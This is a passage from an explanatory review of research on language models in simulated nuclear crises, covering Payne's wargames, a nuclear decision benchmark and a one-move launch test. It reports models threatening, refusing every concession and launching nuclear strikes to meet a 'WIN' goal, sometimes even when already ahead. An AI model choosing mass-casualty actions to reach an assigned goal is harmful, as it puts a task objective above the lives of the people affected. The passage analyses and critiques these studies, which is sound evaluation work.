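The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them, and held steady or escalated after the rest. Nuclear strikes and threats against cities did no better. By one of Payne's counts, opponents backed down after only 4 of 28 actions scoring 450 or more.

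Payne doesn't compare these figures with how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them, so the figures don't show that threats were useless. A model may also have made most of its threats when its opponent was going to escalate anyway.

The list of actions included eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. No model chose any of them in 21 games, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was returning to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

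A simpler explanation is that, under the rules, complying with a threat gained the target nothing. A side that chose a milder action than its opponent lost territory, and surrendering counted as a defeat, just as being crushed did. A real government can save its cities by giving up a border province, but in the simulation nothing saved that way counted towards the result. The models couldn't see the scores, but they could see who gained territory after each turn, and several scenarios warned that backing down would be disastrous.

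The rules also favoured using nuclear weapons over threatening to use them. Until one side had launched a nuclear strike, a threat against cities gained only as much territory as an action scoring 350, which was less than a limited strike gained. Payne designed this rule so that threats would count only after a side had shown it might carry them out. The rule also makes the frequent nuclear strikes weaker evidence of how the models would behave if a strike were not such a good way to gain territory.

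### Other tests of the same models

Two later studies included GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini, although neither repeated Payne's games.

For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about crises that might escalate. Eight models each answered every version of every question five times, which gave about 380,000 responses. In the crisis questions, the models recommended one of five options, from no escalation to nuclear use.

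No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. GPT-5.2 recommended it in fewer than one answer in 10,000. Nuclear threats were much more common, ranging from 8% of answers for Baidu's ERNIE to 22% for Zhipu's GLM.

This figure doesn't directly contradict Payne's 95%, because the two count different things. Payne counted games in which either side ever used a nuclear weapon, and his games contained about 31 choices on average. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one. With a 9% chance per choice, 95% of games would. The models still seem to have been more aggressive in Payne's games, but the difference is far smaller than the gap between the headline figures.

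The benchmark also shows how unreliable a single answer is. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Payne ran only one or two games for each combination of players and story, so his results could easily have differed if he had run the games again.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) uses a much simpler crisis. A model advises the only country with nuclear weapons on the last move of a game, when a launch would destroy the opponent and win with no risk of retaliation. The prompt says that the country's leaders expect the model to "WIN" and doesn't mention civilians or ethics. Each model made the choice 30 times while far behind, level and far ahead.

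| Model | Launched when losing | Launched when level | Launched when winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Opus 4.6 best fits the idea of a desperate gamble, since it launched only when it could not win otherwise. GPT-5.2 launched every time, even when it was so far ahead that it would have won anyway. An agent would do this if it cared only about removing the last doubt about winning.

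None of these studies shows whether people would have been more restrained. Payne reports that Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found models more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. But no people played Payne's game, and people may also be quick to use nuclear weapons in a game when they know that nobody will die.

### Reasoning, imitation or prompts

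In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, the nuclear experts Panda and Reddie (2026) think that training text explains much of the models' aggression. Books on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war. To deter others, governments also publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data. Panda and Reddie add that games between models are evidence about models, not about how human leaders would behave.

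There is good evidence that associations in the training text matter. In the game Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, the model launched in 93% of runs when Touchent told it to reason in English, but in only 37% when the prompt, still in English, told it to reason in Japanese. The Japanese reasoning often brought up moral costs that the prompt hadn't mentioned. A model only working out how to win would have no reason to decide differently in another language. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, the models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The gap might also come from imitation, but it might reflect real differences in the countries' strategies.

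Training text can't explain everything, because the same model behaves very differently across tests. GPT-5.2 almost never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark but always launched in Touchent's game. In Payne's games, it used nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. The goal in the prompt may explain much of this variation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a crisis between two nuclear powers in which the AI players set their own aims and described their moves freely. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear strikes followed.

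League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they present this as a hypothesis. Jensen and colleagues found that alarming language alone has a smaller effect. When they added sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike, GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear recommendations rose by 4.2 percentage points, but there was no significant effect on Claude or Gemini. A rule that only one side can win may matter more than alarming language, although no study has yet varied the two separately.

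The models' written explanations are not enough to establish how much strategic reasoning was involved. Payne made the models write their assessments before choosing, so the assessments could not be justifications invented afterwards. But a model can write a sensible analysis that doesn't determine its action. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 repeatedly wrote that its restraint was losing it territory and then held back again. Terms such as "madman" and "credibility" are even weaker evidence, because a model trained on Schelling's work could use them without working out that the tactic suited its position.

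The choices themselves are better evidence. GPT-5.2 identified the last turn on which it could recover and acted then, and Opus 4.6 launched only when it had to. This is instrumental reasoning in at least a limited sense, because the models' actions changed with what was needed to reach the goal. But the prompts supplied the goal and much of the pressure to pursue it at any cost, and the language experiment shows that other influences can change the choice. So these studies are much stronger evidence that models can find risky moves that serve an assigned goal than that they have a general preference for nuclear war.

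League and Dawson propose running a single model through the same crisis a few hundred times while varying whether it receives a goal and whether it picks moves from a list. Changing the scoring so that any nuclear strike counts as a defeat for both sides would also help. A model that uses nuclear weapons to win should then stop using them, while one imitating what it has read about nuclear crises might continue.
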